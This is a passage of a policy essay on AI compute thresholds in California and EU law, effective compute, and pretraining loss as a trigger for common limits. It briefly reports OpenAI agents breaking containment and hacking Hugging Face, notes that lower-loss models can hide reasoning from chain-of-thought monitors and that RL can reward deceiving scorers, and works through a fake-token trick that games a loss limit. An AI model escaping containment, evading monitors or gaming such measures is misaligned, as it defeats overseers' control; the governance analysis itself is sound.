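It is unclear which models were above the threshold, since Anthropic said "most", not all. In a comment on backslashN's post, the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov argues that the wording is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some earlier Opus models having used less. This is a guess based on assumptions about model size, hardware and prices. If it is right, a 10²⁶ threshold still covers Anthropic's largest models, which probably reach new levels of ability first, but misses many of the cheaper ones. Nesov adds that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and efficiency has since tripled, a new model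 of the same ability would still need about 10²⁶.

凤凰网 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶, even if it didn't limit its own pace. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much of it would go into experiments and synthetic data. A threshold based on a single model's total leaves out much of that compute.

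### Whether the laws still reach the developer

Under SB 53, a single training run above 10²⁶ operations makes a company a frontier developer. If Nesov's guess is right, Anthropic qualifies whatever else it trains, and its revenue makes it a large one. But the Act requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic could legally release a Claude model trained below the threshold without one. A developer that kept every run below the threshold, as Kaplan describes, would have no obligations under the Act, however capable its models were. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵.

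The European threshold is 10²⁵, so it probably covers more of the Claude models, though "considerably less" than 10²⁶ could also mean less than 10²⁵. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but someone first has to find out that such a model is capable enough, and its compute won't have triggered any testing.

Even when a law covers a developer, a particular duty may not apply. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports on OpenAI agents that broke containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold is separate from the compute threshold, so a lower compute figure would not have made the incident reportable.

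In November 2026, California published recommendations that would make the law less dependent on a definition of the frontier. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. If lawmakers apply that testing to every company, small developers with harmless models will have to pay for it too, which is the problem *Transformer* raised. Lawmakers will probably then want some kind of filter again. The state's Department of Technology is due to give its first advice on the existing definitions by 1 January 2027.

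### How ability grows below the threshold

Better algorithms and data are the simplest way for a model with a dangerous ability to end up under a fixed compute threshold, because they reduce the compute needed to train it. In an older projection, the think tank CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, partly because of cheaper hardware.

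Distillation can bring a capability below the threshold sooner because most of the computation was already done to train the teacher model. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens, at 2 operations per parameter per token, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student model with 50 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 3 × 10²³. Even if the regulator counts the synthetic data, as the EU does, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁴, about an eighth of the European threshold. Training the teacher may have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, but on a natural reading those operations don't count toward the student's total. If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer may not know how large it is.

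New York's original $5 million clause was meant to close this gap. Under the clause, coverage depended on where a model came from as well as how much compute it took. But a regulator needs to know about the teacher model to apply it, and a company that distilled a rival's model against the rival's terms of use has good reason not to disclose that.

A developer can also modify a finished model. Under SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have counted as a new covered model, and one fine-tuned with less as a derivative of the original. In the EU, Commission guidelines treat a company that modifies another company's model as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than about a third of the original's compute. Fine-tuning seldom comes near either threshold, but a small amount can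 add a specific skill or remove a safeguard, and a regulator can learn very little about which has happened from the number of operations.

The last route, using more compute when the model runs, leaves training compute unchanged. A model allowed to work longer, try several approaches and check its work can solve problems it fails on a small compute budget. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results suggesting that tests with modest limits on this compute understate what models can do in cyber tasks. The institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limits changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance.

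*Transformer* suggests counting reinforcement learning or inference compute as well. Counting reinforcement learning compute is feasible, and California already does it. Counting inference compute is much harder, because the developer doesn't know in advance how much users will devote to a task, and one customer may use a thousand times as much as another on the same model. A popular model's total inference compute can also exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude without making the model any more dangerous. The relevant measure is the compute used on a single hard task, and a regulator could only cap that or require tests at a generous compute budget.

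### Harmless models above the threshold

A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no cause for concern. A model's training compute never falls, so the number of models above the threshold can only grow. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above that figure by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with 90% confidence in each range. It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before.

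Those forecasts date from April 2025 and depend on training runs continuing to grow. Judging by the figures for Claude, the forecast for 10²⁶ may be too high, since a leading developer has needed fewer runs of that size than people thought. The forecast for 10²⁵ seems more reliable. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a developer whose largest run is 10²⁴ FLOP would cross the European threshold in about 20 months, though its model might be well behind the frontier by then.

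The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expects advances in computing to bring more developers under SB 53, a law aimed at the best-resourced ones, and calls this "scope creep". Heim and Koessler list the same problem among the reasons for raising a threshold over time, along with the possibility that models above it turn out to pose little risk. If the threshold stayed fixed, regulators would spend their limited staff time on a growing number of notifications from companies that can hardly afford the paperwork.

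The two errors call for opposite corrections. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶, but Anthropic considers the American threshold, which is already 10²⁶, too high.

There may be no compute threshold that covers newer, more capable models without also covering older, weaker ones. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Transformer* uses it as an example of a model that cannot design a bioweapon. If any frontier Claude model of 2026 used less compute than that, every threshold low enough to cover it would also cover GPT-4.

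## Adjusting compute thresholds by rule

GPT-4 and a much more capable model trained three years later with the same number of operations have the same raw compute. Effective compute, which corrects for algorithmic efficiency, can distinguish them, at least in principle. If efficiency rose tenfold a year from 2023 to 2026, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 achieved as much as 2 × 10²⁸ would have in 2023, a thousand times GPT-4's total. Correcting for efficiency is one way to adjust a compute threshold without a new political decision each time. A regulator could also lower the threshold on a schedule or tie it to the largest training run, and a legislature can delegate the adjustments to an agency.

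### Effective compute as a signal to test again

To calculate effective compute, a developer needs an older training recipe as a baseline and a curve showing how that recipe's results improve with more compute. The developer measures the new model's performance and uses the curve to find how much compute the old recipe would have needed to match it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement equivalent to training the baseline model with K times the compute.

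Suppose the baseline model took 10²⁵ FLOP, and the part of its loss that more compute can remove follows the curve

R(C) = 0.30 × (C / 10²⁵)^(−0.15)

If the new model reaches R = 0.24, the old recipe would have needed (0.30 / 0.24)^(1/0.15) times as much compute to match it, or about 4.4 times. If the new model actually took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, extra compute accounts for a factor of 1.5, and better algorithms and data account for the remaining factor of 3. The result depends heavily on the exponent. The increase would be 6.4-fold with an exponent of 0.12 and 3.5-fold with 0.18. A developer that re-tests at every fourfold increase would therefore have to test the model if the exponent were 0.12 or 0.15, but not if it were 0.18.

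Three leading developers wrote such a multiple into their early frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for new evaluations at every increase of more than twofold, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind, in version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's rule was to test after a fourfold increase or six months of post-training improvements. It measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect.

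These rules required more frequent tests when progress was faster. If compute and efficiency each triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. A twofold rule then requires a test about every four months, a fourfold rule every seven and a half months, and a sixfold rule every ten. At that pace, Anthropic's six-month rule and Google's three-month rule would usually have required a test before the compute rules did. If compute grows fourfold and efficiency tenfold, effective compute grows fortyfold a year, and the intervals shrink to about two, four and a half, and six months.

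The multiple also determined Google's margin of safety. Google planned "early warning" tests that a model would pass before it came within a sixfold increase in compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous level. Without that margin, a model could become dangerous between two rounds of testing. Google estimated that a model trained with six times the compute would be about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the usual practice of increasing model size and training data by the same factor, since compute grows with their product and the square root of 6 is about 2.4.

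Anthropic also committed to using effective compute to decide which pretraining to pause. If one of its models required stronger security that wasn't ready, it would pause the pretraining of any model with at least as much effective compute. The officer responsible for the policy could also set a limit below fourfold for further training when a model was just under a capability threshold.

Anthropic and Google have since replaced the multiples with judgements about capability. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic commits to a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, with an exception for some low-risk releases. After later rounds of post-training, Google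 uses the model's origin, size and general benchmark results to judge whether its capabilities have changed materially. Google may test more often if rapid progress makes its safety margin too small.

OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to new or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. Raw compute still matters in OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers duties under the EU AI Act and depends on the legal thresholds.

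The change probably reflects a shift in where progress comes from. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, on datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, and called how to do so an open research question. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and post-training for reasoning. A measurement taken before those steps misses much of the capability they add.

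A developer can calculate effective compute for its own models because it has the old training recipe, the loss curves and the exact compute figures, and it can train extra small models to fill gaps in the curve. An outsider usually has none of these. Heim and Koessler add that nobody has agreed on which performance measure to use, at what stage to take it, or which prompting techniques to allow. Loss follows a smooth curve but is a poor measure of danger, while a benchmark is closer to the danger but easier to game. Publishing effective compute alongside raw compute would also reveal a company's algorithmic progress to its rivals. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommend that companies use effective compute internally but advise regulators against using it for now.

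Outsiders may therefore have lost less than it seems when companies dropped the multiples. Only the developer could have checked a "fourfold" increase, even though it sounds much easier to check than "significantly more capable".

### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

A regulator can avoid measuring each model by assuming a rate of progress in advance:

T(t) = T₀ × g⁻ᵗ

T₀ is the starting threshold and t is the number of years since it was set. The rule requires only T₀, g and the date, so a developer can calculate next year's threshold before planning a run. If g is right, the threshold will continue to cover new models of the same ability. The regulator can avoid covering GPT-4 and other old models by applying each reduction only to training runs that begin after it takes effect.

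The schedule carries forward any mistake in T₀. Many Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a schedule that starts from 10²⁶ would miss them, along with equally capable models in every later year.

An error in g is worse because it compounds. A regulator could limit the error by finding the recent models that reach a fixed ability with the least compute each year and resetting the threshold to the amount they used. But this requires reliable compute figures from developers, and a committee would have to choose among estimation methods that disagree by a factor of ten or more. Much of the political argument would then move to that committee.

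Even if g is exactly right, the threshold eventually falls to a level that small firms can reach. For example, a firm with one server of eight A100 chips can perform about 8 × 10²¹ operations by running it for three months at 40% of full speed. The table shows when a schedule starting from 10²⁶ in January 2027 would fall to that level. The last column assumes that the firm buys a new server for the same money and that computation per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year.

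| Assumed g | Today's eight-chip server | A new server at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2035 | 2033 |
| 6 | 2032 | 2031 |
| 10 | 2031 | 2030 |
| 60 | 2029 | 2029 |

After that, the threshold does little to narrow down which developers a regulator should watch. A great many firms, university departments and hobbyists own or can rent a server like this, and a regulator has no practical way to know what they all train. Barnett describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Distributed training could cause this problem sooner, since a developer could split one large run across many clusters, each too small for the government to monitor.

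Under the regime Barnett considers, governments would also restrict research that undermines the threshold, which means slowing g. That is a far larger intervention than asking developers to notify a regulator. Barnett also warns that these restrictions, which are designed for human researchers, would be much less effective once AI systems can do the research.

### Tying the threshold to the largest run

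Heim and Koessler describe another automatic rule, which sets the threshold at the compute of the largest training run so far, or at a tenth of it. The regulator must know the size of that run but doesn't need an estimate of g. The rule keeps attention on developers near the frontier, and the number of models it covers stays fairly steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. They expect the yearly number to keep rising under a fixed threshold.

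The drawback of this stability is that the threshold no longer corresponds to any fixed level of danger. Suppose the largest run starts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and grows fourfold a year, and that a dangerous ability initially takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the threshold. With g = 6, the threshold and the compute needed for that ability diverge quickly.

| Years later | Largest run | Threshold | Compute needed for the ability | Threshold ÷ compute needed |
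|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 24 |
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 576 |
| 3 | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²³ | 13,824 |

With the relative threshold, a developer could have the ability after three years using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute at which the regulator starts to check. A fixed threshold would be only 216 times too high by then, so for this purpose the relative threshold is much worse than leaving the threshold unchanged.

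The fourfold annual growth is an assumption. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. At that rate, the threshold would rise about 35-fold in three years instead of 64-fold. If developers put more of their compute into experiments and synthetic data, the largest training run might grow even more slowly.

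The rule also lets one company influence every other company's duties. A developer that trains a model with ten times the previous record for compute raises the threshold tenfold, and competitors' next models may no longer be covered even though they are as capable as models that were covered before. If the company keeps the size of its training run secret, the regulator sets the threshold too low and covers more models than it intended.

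A relative threshold is reasonable for spotting new abilities early, since the largest runs are a likely place for them to appear. It is poorly suited to tracking an existing ability, because it leaves out developers who reproduce that ability with relatively little compute.

### Asking an agency to update the number

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. The American executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to regularly revise the technical conditions for reporting, but the threshold was still 10²⁶ when President Trump revoked the order.

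In the EU, Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each have three months to object and can extend that by another three. As of December 2026, the threshold is still the original 10²⁵.

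The Act gives the Commission reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold. It mentions algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it. But it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On Heim and Koessler's reading, the Commission would therefore have to adjust the threshold as the most advanced models improve. While the largest training runs keep growing, that could mean raising it.

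The Act also mentions increased hardware efficiency, which they suspect reflects a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more people afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but they don't make the resulting model more dangerous. The provision leaves out better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in how well society can cope with them.

California's procedure involves even less automatic adjustment. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can change them. The department hasn't yet made its first recommendations, so the procedure hasn't changed the threshold. If the legislature acted on them in its 2027 session, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028. At a g of 10, the compute needed for a given ability would fall tenfold while the bill went through. It would fall by a factor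 of about 1.8 even during a three-month European objection period, or 3.2 during a six-month one, and further while the Commission prepared its proposal.

Heim and Koessler suggested reviewing the American threshold at least every couple of months. That is much more often than either legislature's procedure allows, but an agency could keep to that schedule if its decisions took effect immediately.

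### Two earlier thresholds that moved

American export controls on fast computers used thresholds that officials revised by hand. From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to military users in countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary processors soon approached that speed, and the government repeatedly raised its limits. By early 2002 the limit for those countries was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the 1996 limit.

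A 1997 law slowed the process by requiring the president to report to Congress and wait 180 days before raising the related speed at which exporters had to notify the government. The limits came to follow what officials could realistically control. A 2,000-MTOPS computer was as useful to a weapons designer in 2002 as in 1996, but it had become an ordinary product.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because the export limits were partly meant to preserve a lead over rivals, which a limit can do even as it rises with technology. If a threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous ability rose in the same way, it would miss models that have that ability. Officials could also work out a computer's speed from its specifications, whereas they depend on the developer to tell them how much compute went into a model. And the computing needed for a given weapons calculation didn't fall several-fold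 every year, as it does for a given AI capability.

American merger law adjusts its threshold by formula. Companies must notify the antitrust agencies before a merger above a certain size. Congress set that size at $15 million in 1976 and left it there until 2000, so inflation brought in deals that were smaller and smaller in real terms. Congress then raised the figure to $50 million and indexed it to gross national product from 2005. The Federal Trade Commission publishes the new number each year, and by 2025 it had reached $126.4 million without another vote in Congress.

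Indexing works for merger thresholds because government statisticians with no stake in mergers already publish the index, and it moves by only a few per cent a year, so a small error hardly matters. No official statistic exists for g, and a plausible error in estimating it could double or halve an AI threshold within a year. The agencies can also challenge a merger that fell below the notification threshold and have it undone, but nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

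### Which way the threshold should move

The case for lowering a threshold is that the same ability takes less compute every year. Post-training can also add to a model's ability after pretraining. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements of this kind.

They also give several reasons for raising the threshold. Regulators set low thresholds partly because they didn't know which models were dangerous, so they can raise these as they learn more. Society may also get better at defending itself. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that responsible work at the frontier can give others time to prepare defences before an ability spreads. A higher threshold would also spare small developers and the regulator some of the growing paperwork.

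Stronger defences can go straight into the schedule. Let d be the factor by which the tolerable level of ability rises each year, measured in effective compute. The threshold then follows

T(t) = T₀ × (d / g)ᵗ

If defences do not change, d is 1 and the threshold falls at the full rate g. If d is 2 and g is 6, the threshold falls threefold a year. If defences improve as fast as algorithms, it stays constant, and if they improve faster, it rises. This is why Heim and Koessler treat algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall. However, d is even harder to estimate than g. It also differs between dangers, since software companies can release a patch in days while a new vaccine takes much longer. And d can be less than 1 if attackers become more numerous or benefit more from AI than defenders do.

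The burden on small firms is a weaker reason for a higher threshold. Raising the threshold saves them work, but society then accepts more risk, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge. Better algorithms make this trade-off harder because they bring in more small developers and also make each one's model more capable. It seems better to lower the threshold and make the first duty very light, such as a short notification, with expensive tests only for models that give further reason for concern. California already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues, although a revenue test would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model from them.

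Raising and lowering a compute threshold may need different procedures, since a threshold that only selects models for testing does less harm if it is too low than if it is too high. An expert board could therefore have the power to lower the threshold within days of a major efficiency gain, with the cut expiring after six months unless the regulator confirms it.

A rule could require published evidence that the newly exempt models are harmless before the threshold rises, and could then raise it in small daily steps. Gradual steps matter most if runs above the threshold are banned. A single large increase at the end of a pause would let every developer start a much bigger run at once, and capabilities could jump before anyone had tested models of intermediate size. Suddenly lowering the threshold would also be more disruptive under a ban, because it could stop work in progress, so developers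 would need a quick way to appeal.

A fast procedure for lowering the threshold only helps if the board learns about efficiency gains, which developers have commercial reasons to keep secret. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed how little compute most of Anthropic's models from that year had used. Many of them were already on sale by then, so a board relying on public information would have acted months too late.

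## Pretraining loss as a trigger

A trigger based on pretraining loss would depend on what pretraining achieved instead of how much compute it used, so a regulator wouldn't need to hear about each efficiency gain. If a new algorithm reaches a given loss with a third of the compute, a trigger set at that loss also fires at a third of the compute. Nobody has to estimate g or amend the rule. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use loss to compare their models and set shared limits. Kaplan's article on pacing the frontier is Anthropic's reply.

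### What the loss measures

A language model processes text as a series of tokens. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and their average, the loss L, is 0.77. Perplexity is e^L, here about 2.2, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. A lower loss means better prediction, so this trigger fires when the loss falls to the cut-off.

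Equal reductions in loss do not bring equal gains in ability. Part of the loss, the E in the scaling law, comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports Pachocki's caveat that nobody knows how large this part is, and that small reductions near it could bring large gains in intelligence. With the exponent of 0.15 from the earlier effective-compute example, the old recipe would need about 6 times as much compute to cut loss from 0.76 to 0.70 if E is 0.50, but about 190 times as much if E is 0.65. If a developer spaced a series of limits evenly in loss, the last step could therefore be a far larger advance than the first.

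### Pachocki's data and proposal

OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For models since GPT-3.5, it has measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. Pachocki published 13 of these measurements, plus one for an unnamed internal model. Some of the 13 cover several products built on one pretrained model. The values below come from 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026).

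| Date | Model | Loss | OpenAI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | Fluent conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | Improves by thinking before answering |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | |
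| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | Useful programmer |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | Cybersecurity expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.732 | |

Pachocki's case for loss starts from the claim that surprising new abilities come mostly from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning and other later methods mainly draw out what the pretrained model already contains. Loss also remains usable as models improve, while benchmarks do not. We would learn almost nothing about GPT-2 from today's tests, and GPT-4 came close to full marks on the tests of GPT-3's day, but loss can be measured for all three models. Loss also seems to have mattered in practice, since OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems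 one after another once it reached about 0.76.

Extrapolating from this, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. They may be abilities that nobody tests for today. Unlike a dangerous-capability evaluation, a loss trigger can cover dangers that nobody has thought of, but it doesn't show which danger has arrived.

The proposal has two parts. First, leading developers should agree on how to evaluate models in that range, how to attack the safety arguments for them, and what to disclose, all by the time anyone first uses such models. Second, developers should adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring,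 the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Loss has a particular connection to that milestone. According to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI report of 10 November found that as loss falls, models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. A model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning can also leave a bad plan out of what it writes. Loss therefore tracks both rising ability and a weakening safeguard, though the report calls it an imperfect measure of how easy a model is to monitor.

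Pachocki hasn't said what the first limit should be, how anyone would enforce it, or who would check the measurements. A trigger needs a measure and a cut-off, and so far there is only a measure and a range to worry about.

### The bend in early 2026

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days after OpenAI released them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 points and left out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR later widened this estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

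Anyone planning a limit needs to know which rate will continue. Going from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to a released model at 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one. The internal model is already almost halfway to 0.70.

Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 speed-up to long-term research and investment in compute, and only part to automation. The pretraining team credited people with every important idea behind GPT-6 Astra, but for GPT-6.2 Astra some researchers said OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, had contributed key insights. If automation's share keeps growing, the new rate could last or increase.

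The LessWrong writer gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The flat part of the curve would then be as unusual as the steep part. A single line from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra falls by about 0.041 a year, and at that rate a released model would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half. This seems the most sensible rate to plan around for someone who accepts gw's account, but anyone setting a limit that has to be ready in time should probably assume the faster rate.

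The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Mowshowitz adds that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens were 5% longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.861 in the older units, and the flat stretch would be missing about 0.04 of real progress. The bend would be gentler but would remain, because the tokenizer changed almost two years before the bend.

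Recent models may also train on more code, which would lower their loss on code without making them much better at anything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and the three agreed closely, which is evidence against this. Anthropic's loss, measured on different code, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and an artefact limited to OpenAI wouldn't explain that.

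Neither METR's own capability index nor the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, shows a matching bend. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. Of the two kinds of improvement, lower loss and better use of output tokens, OpenAI's models would then have made mainly one before 2026 and more of the other since. This is only a hypothesis, from a note that METR reviewed less than its usual reports, but it leads directly to Anthropic's main objection.

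### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that it misses the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which greatly increased capability but barely changed loss.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the comparisons Kaplan uses, which score models on Anthropic's internal version of ECI, called AECI. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140. The OpenAI models are further apart.

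| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss trigger set at 0.89 in early 2025 would have fired for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5 or for o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. No loss threshold could have separated o1 from GPT-4o, because they have the same pretraining loss.

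Ivanov's study estimates how fast this gap grows. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that improvement (35% to 75%) would have continued even if loss had stayed the same. Two years after developers agree on a loss limit, a model exactly at the limit would score about 14 points higher than a model at the limit did when they agreed on it.

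Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, and that this might be the right amount of slowdown. The estimate may not apply to closed models. It also covers a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they could move money and researchers from pretraining to other work.

Kaplan objects that if a limit covers only pretraining, developers will scale up reinforcement learning instead: "That may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief). One plausible reason is that in reinforcement learning, a model can sometimes score well by deceiving whoever does the scoring. But a limit on loss doesn't have to leave post-training unlimited. Pachocki's wording includes "other measurements", and the objection is weaker if developers agree on them.

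The underlying disagreement is about where a model's capabilities come from. If later training only draws out what the model learned in pretraining, the gains available at a fixed loss should eventually run out, so a limit on loss would in time limit overall capability. If reinforcement learning can keep adding new capabilities, those gains might not run out. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 shows a large gain, but neither it nor Ivanov's straight-line fit to 18 months of data shows whether the gains end.

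Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers can change the measured loss through how they set up training or format the test. A developer who wants to avoid the trigger needs a higher loss, which is usually easier to produce than a lower one. Suppose a model with a true loss of 0.69 moves a tenth of every real token's probability to a token that never occurs. Each correct token now gets 0.9 times its former probability, so the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or 0.105, to about 0.795. By this measure, the model is now weaker than GPT-6 Astra. Any user can set the software to ignore the fake token, and the model then works exactly as before.

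An auditor with access to the model would catch a trick that crude. The auditor would find it harder to object if a developer moved some of its code data from pretraining to a later stage, because there is no agreed definition of where pretraining stops. The pretraining loss on code would rise, but the finished model might be almost as capable. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman expects such gaming to be easy, and also considers limits on models the wrong target for slowing AI development. Davidmanheim replies that, deliberate sabotage aside, pretraining loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives. Both may be right, because hardly anyone has had a reason to try gaming it yet. Kaplan suggests that scrutiny from regulators might deter such gaming.

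Kaplan would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, rather than loss alone. The ability to evade monitoring is closer than loss to the danger that worries both Anthropic and OpenAI. But Kaplan's list has no cut-offs either, and he concedes that the evidence is preliminary and that a solid science of alignment doesn't exist. Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers.

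### Comparing two developers

A common limit on loss also needs a common unit, and loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to predict on average, so Anthropic's loss per token comes out lower and its models look closer to any given limit. OpenAI employees answered that Pachocki hadn't proposed a specific rule and that adjusting for the tokenizer wasn't hard.

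The arithmetic is indeed simple. The model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the total loss over the text barely depends on where the tokenizer makes its cuts. Dividing that total by the number of bytes (units of stored text, one for each ordinary character in English or code) instead of the number of tokens removes the difference. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts natural-log units, called nats, into bits:

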